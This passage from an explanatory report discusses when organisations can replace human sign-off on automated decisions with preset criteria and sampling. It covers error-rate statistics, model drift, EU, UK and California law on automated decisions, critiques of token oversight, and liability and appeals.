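Gradual changes are the hardest to notice. Suppose the shop's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Over ten weeks, a sample of 20 refunds a week would contain about eight errors instead of four. But the shop would see eight or more errors about 5% of the time even if the rate had stayed at 2%, and only about half the time if it had doubled. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day, it would have made about 1,400 extra mistakes by then.

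The shop can improve on this without checking more cases if it chooses some of them deliberately, such as the largest refunds or requests from new countries. It should record those separately because they are more likely to contain errors, and adding them to the random sample would make the overall error rate look higher than it is.

### When the evidence goes out of date

Error rates can change when conditions change, even if the code stays the same. When the warehouse began delivering on Sundays, a delivery function with a perfect record began making errors. Statisticians call this drift. Because the code hasn't changed, nothing in the team's usual process prompts anyone to check the function.

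The model can change too, sometimes without the company's knowledge. Yorke ran the eight combinations in April 2026 and repeated one of them in September, using a general name for the model instead of a dated version. The provider could have changed which model that name referred to, so Yorke couldn't tell whether differences between the April and September answers came from the settings or from the time between the runs. A company that relies on a clean record should request a dated version and treat a move to a new one as a change to the system.

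A new version of a system can be as accurate as the old one but make different errors. Yorke's eight combinations differed by about two percentage points in accuracy, yet they disagreed on 24.3% of questions. In refund decisions, a new version could make the same number of errors but affect different customers, perhaps all in one country. The team should therefore compare the old and new versions case by case. Some answers will differ by chance, since two identical runs of Yorke's main combination disagreed on 2.78% of questions. A person can then read only the cases where the versions differ by more than that, or where the new version got an old case wrong.

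Rerunning old cases takes little effort because the team already knows the right answers. But it can't reveal errors on new kinds of request, and it proves little if the provider trained the new version on those old cases. After an update, the team should bring approval back for a while, or at least check a much larger sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written approval from every party for amendments to Nolla's safety plan. A company could require the same kind of sign-off for a new model, so that an automatic update can't silently replace the one with the clean record.

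### Restoring approval

It's best to set the triggers for restoring approval before removing it, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. Some triggers apply to a single case. In a third Utah pilot, for renewals of psychiatric drugs, the system must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Other triggers should restore approval for a whole class of decisions, most obviously a count of errors in the weekly sample.

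The limit has to allow for chance. Suppose the shop accepts an error rate of 2% and wants to detect a rise to 10%.

| Restore approval if the week's sample has | Chance in a week if the rate is still 2% | Chance in a week if it has risen to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in 20 cases | 33% | 88% |
| Three or more errors in 20 cases | 0.7% | 32% |
| Six or more errors in 100 cases | 1.5% | 94% |

With 20 cases, the shop must either accept constant false alarms or wait about three weeks on average to notice that errors have become five times as common. With 100 cases, it can avoid both. If it can check only 20, the stricter rule could trigger a larger sample the following week instead of immediately restoring approval.

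Some events should restore human approval without waiting for an error count. One leaked customer file is enough, because such errors are so rare that a sample will almost never contain one. A sudden change in how many cases the system sends to people is also a warning, because the requests may have changed or the confidence score may no longer mean what it did.

The company also needs people who can take over. If the shop decides 1,000 cases a day and a proper review takes 27 minutes, restoring approval for all of them would take about 56 full-time reviewers. AWS recommends deciding beforehand what to do if no reviewer is available, such as passing the request to someone else or falling back to a safe default. The shop could pay small refunds and hold the rest. It should also keep a few people reviewing ordinary cases throughout, so they stay in practice.

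## Who is answerable when no person signs off

Suppose the online shop's system wrongly closes a customer's account for fraud, and nobody approved the closure. The customer may ask whether the shop was allowed to do that, who will answer for the mistake, and how to get someone to listen. Having a person sign off can satisfy a law that requires a human decision, identifies someone to blame, and may give the customer someone to argue with.

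One signature doesn't necessarily serve all three purposes. An official who signs a thousand refusals a day may satisfy the law without hearing from anyone affected. A company that wants to drop a signature has to find out which purposes the signature served and what else could serve them.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess benefit claims or form part of a medical device. Coding agents and delivery-date functions normally fall outside these rules.

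*Article 14* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These requirements don't call for a person to approve each output, so a benefits agency might comply by having trained staff watch the system's decisions and reverse the wrong ones. But oversight must also match the risk. If staff couldn't reverse a mistake before it did serious harm, approval beforehand may be the only effective form of oversight.

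The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act's explanatory text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match and allows the person operating the system to be one of the two. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most likely users.

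None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of system | Oversight duty applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
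| Regulated products and their safety components, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The rules don't apply to other systems already in use on the starting date unless their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore start using a hiring system in November 2027 and never have to comply, as long as its design stays much the same.

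It is also unclear how anyone will test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained, but finding out whether they would press the button when they should requires an experiment, for example one with planted errors.

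### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

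In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a lending process with a person at the final step. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could be left without an explanation of their score, because the bank couldn't give one and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

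A clerk's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't keep the process outside Article 22 if the score has effectively determined the outcome. The court didn't say how often a clerk would have to overrule the score for the process to fall outside it. Counting how often clerks do so wouldn't be conclusive, since even a clerk who reads every file carefully would rarely overrule an accurate score.

Article 22 hasn't changed since the judgment, but EU lawmakers are considering amendments. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to restate the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon a prohibition with limited exceptions.

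Member states have resisted too. The Council of the EU's April working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use. A bank could rely on the exception even if a clerk could have made the same decision. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament should settle its own in February, and the final negotiations can begin only after that.

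### Britain allows more automation

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally automate significant decisions if it informs people about them and lets people make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

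The safeguards apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains that a person must review every decision before it takes effect, understand the system, consider the relevant facts and have authority to change the result. Checking a random sample isn't enough, and neither is designing the system, because the designer can't influence a particular person's case.

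If the shop replaces approval with a well-tested criterion and a weekly sample, the ICO would still treat its significant decisions as automated. That is lawful for most decisions if the shop provides the safeguards. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* tells employers they can either accept that a process is automated and protect the people it affects, or give a person a real part in it. An employer that adds a token approver does neither. The ICO (2026) has found evidence that organisations apply the test for meaningful involvement inconsistently.

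Some preset criteria may escape these rules. In the ICO's example, a business decides which payment cards it accepts, and a machine then rejects the others. The ICO considers this the business's decision, not the machine's, because the machine only applies a simple rule and doesn't evaluate anyone's personal information. That reasoning clearly doesn't exempt a model that scores customers for fraud. A formula like Robodebt's is harder to classify, because people set it in advance but it worked on personal records. If regulators treated such formulas as simple rules, the people affected would lose these safeguards just when a rule might be too crude for their case.

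The same Act has a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never looked at it. Mitchell and colleagues' tired approver would also pass this test, but should fail the ICO's.

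### Requiring a person only for refusals

Some laws require human sign-off to refuse a request but not to approve one. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has applied to health insurers since January 2025. It bars software from acting to "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) explains. A physician or another qualified professional has to make those decisions, but the ban doesn't mention approvals.

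Lawyers disagree about whether approvals are exempt. Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, conclude that a professional must decide those too, but the bill's history suggests otherwise. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the bill as introduced required a physician to supervise AI tools used in decisions to "approve, modify, or deny" care. The ban in the final law leaves out "approve".

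The California Medical Association, which sponsored the bill, cited reports that insurers' algorithms had wrongly denied necessary care (*CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere with*, 2024). Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that an algorithm doesn't fully understand a patient's history, according to the California Senate. That is a reason to involve a physician, but it applies to approvals as much as refusals.

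A better argument for the asymmetry is that the two mistakes harm different parties. If the software wrongly approves a scan, the insurer loses money, so it has good reason to fix the software. If it wrongly refuses one, the insurer saves money and the patient misses the scan, perhaps without knowing that the refusal was a mistake. A compulsory check is most useful where the company making the decision has little reason of its own to look for errors.

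Checking only the refusals also saves a lot of work. Suppose software recommends approving 900 of 1,000 requests and refusing 100, and a physician needs 15 minutes to review each request. Reviewing only the refusals takes 25 hours instead of 250. With the same staff, the insurer could give each refused patient much more attention.

Britain's new rules for police use of personal data have a similar asymmetry, because only decisions with an adverse effect count as significant. But favourable decisions can also do harm. An unnecessary operation can injure a patient, and in the Utah pilots the dangerous mistake is to issue a prescription, not to withhold one. Favourable and adverse decisions also can't be separated when people compete for the same thing. An employer can't automate only the acceptances for a single job, because accepting one applicant means rejecting the rest.

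### Green's case against oversight mandates

All of these laws assume that a person's involvement protects someone. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded from the evidence that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Reviewers miss errors and overrule algorithms at the wrong times.

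Green also argues, more originally, that such policies can make matters worse. An agency that wants to use a dubious algorithm can answer its critics by promising that a person will make the final decision. The promise makes the algorithm seem acceptable, so the agency adopts a system it might otherwise have had to reject. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

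He would require the agency to justify the system before using it. The agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the system only with democratic approval. For example, an agency that wanted officers to check fraud findings would have to test how many false findings they catch before relying on their checks.

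One objection is that weak oversight may still be better than none. Michigan's investigators let many false fraud findings through, but the state reversed a smaller share of their cases than of the computer's cases, so they may have spared some people a false accusation. Green could fairly reply that a system wrong so often even after human review should never have been used, and that the investigators' presence made it look respectable.

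The objection that institutions fail too is harder to answer. Robodebt went ahead despite legal advice, and a public review would have helped only if the public had seen that advice. A review before use also can't account for every later change, so an agency would have to repeat it.

Green wrote about governments, and a private company has no voters to consult. A regulator can fill part of that role, as Utah does by agreeing on the stages of each prescription pilot in advance. For an ordinary software team, the closest equivalent is probably a manager outside the team who has to see the evidence before human approval is removed.

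A company that wants to drop approval just to save time will find little support in Green's argument. If the approver was never catching errors, the system already lacked an effective check, and removing the approver does not fix that.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers at the person's expense.

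One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. The operators made serious mistakes, and much of the early blame fell on them, but they were acting on misleading information from a control room that other people had designed.

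A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road with her bicycle. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent their complacency. Uber had set the car's factory-installed emergency braking to turn off whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

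Vasquez was partly to blame, because watching the road was the job. But Uber had assigned a job that people do badly, and it could have made the car safer without relying on the driver's attention. The same is true of a company that has one programmer approve 200 diffs a day. The programmer should answer for approving a change without reading it, and the company should answer for setting a workload that made reading impossible.

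Laws on oversight could strengthen this effect. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if an AI system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed its instructions for use. A provider could write instructions that nobody can follow at the speed the work requires, then cite them after an accident.

### Who owns the criterion

If nobody approves each output, a company can name one person who answers for the criterion. In the shop, a refunds manager might choose the confidence threshold, the size of the weekly sample and the number of errors that brings back human approval. It is fair to ask the manager to defend these choices. If the manager accepted a 1% error rate without evidence that the system could meet it, that was the manager's mistake. One wrong refund out of a thousand may not be anyone's mistake, but the shop should still correct it.

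The manager responsible for the criterion needs the power to change it, stop the system and pay for a larger sample. Without that power, the manager is another person blamed for failures they could do little to prevent. The role must also pass to someone else when the manager leaves, or soon nobody at the shop will remember choosing the criterion.

Intercom ties responsibility more closely to each change. Even when its agent approves the code, the engineer who releases it must watch it go live and be ready to undo it. Engineers can also request a human review at any time. This gives them real control over faults that show up quickly, but much less over faults that stay hidden for months in code nobody read.

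### Logs and outside audit

A log can replace some of the evidence that a signature used to provide. Intercom labels every change its agent approves and records the review comments, the test results, the approval and the merge. The company says that before expanding the system, it involved its auditors, Schellman, to confirm that this evidence would meet the requirements of SOC 2 and several other standards. Intercom believes auditors expect the same evidence whether a person or an AI approved the change.

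This is encouraging for companies that keep human approval mainly because they think their auditors insist on it. But the account comes from Intercom rather than Schellman, and it doesn't include an audit result. Another auditor might want more, especially from a company that lets an agent approve large changes or keeps poorer records.

This kind of audit also establishes less than customers may assume. It can show that a company followed its own process for approving changes, but not that the process catches errors. If the agent missed half of all serious bugs, its log would look just as complete. To audit results, an auditor would need something like a sample of approved changes to recheck, or planted errors that the company didn't know about in advance.

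For decisions about people, the log should record which versions of the criterion and the model the company used, along with their inputs and results. The company can then find every customer affected by a faulty criterion, though it can't tell from the log whether the criterion was fair or lawful.

### Liability and insurance

StrongDM's rules forbid people to review the code for its access software. Stanford Law School's analysis of the company discusses who would be liable if that software failed because of an error no human had seen. It could be the engineers who designed the process, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. According to the analysis, product liability, professional licensing and warranties all developed on the assumption that somebody had looked at the work.

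The analysis probably overstates the uncertainty about who is answerable. A customer's contract is normally with the seller, and the seller can't usually escape its promises by saying that nobody read the code. The analysis is more convincing about how little protection those promises give. Software contracts have long disclaimed nearly all liability, and the same wording now covers products that no person has reviewed. Even if the seller explains how its agents checked the software, most buyers can't evaluate the explanation.

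The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, will give consumers more protection. Under it, a manufacturer can be liable for injuries and some other losses from defective software even if nobody was careless. An injured person therefore doesn't need to identify the human who should have caught the bug. But the directive covers only individuals' losses, so StrongDM's corporate customers would still depend on their contracts.

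A vendor could offer better terms, such as a warranty that the software meets a stated score on agreed scenarios. The Stanford analysis identifies no vendor that does. Investors might see such a warranty as an unnecessary risk, and insurers have no category for software that no person has reviewed.

Insurers also have reason to be cautious because a preset criterion can cause many claims at once, even if the average loss is the same as with human clerks. If 20 clerks each make occasional mistakes with refunds, the shop's losses will be fairly steady from month to month. A single criterion might work perfectly for a year, then wrongly refuse every customer in one country. An insurer that covered many companies using the same model could face claims from all of them together. Caps on each decision and a quick way to stop the system would make such losses easier to insure. But insurance only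 pays for the damage, and a customer may also want an explanation or a corrected record.

### What preset criteria can't do

| Requirement | Can a preset criterion meet it? |
|---|---|
| A company's own rule for approving code | Yes, if the company changes the rule and its auditors accept the evidence |
| UK rules on significant decisions | Usually, but a person must be available to intervene, and limits apply to sensitive data |
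| GDPR Article 22 | Only within the exceptions, usually with a person available on request |
| AI Act oversight of high-risk systems | In part; a program can raise an alarm, but people must be able to override and stop the system |
| AI Act check of biometric matches | No, unless the law has waived the two-person rule |
| California's rule on refusing care | No, though software may be able to approve care |

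Even where the law allows preset criteria to determine a decision, it usually lets people appeal to a human. Appeals are the hardest part to automate because they are often about something the criteria left out. Suppose a shop closes a customer's account for claiming six refunds in a month, and the customer explains that the courier had crushed all six parcels. A second program that checked the number of refunds against the limit would confirm the closure, because the limit makes no exception for damaged parcels.

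A person who hears an appeal can help only if they have the authority to depart from the rule. If the shop's staff must uphold every closure that followed the criterion correctly, the customer can talk to them but has no real appeal. Customers also need to know that the system closed their account and why, or they can't explain what it got wrong. If carrying out a decision before the appeal is heard would do serious harm, as when it stops a benefit that pays someone's rent, the organisation should wait.
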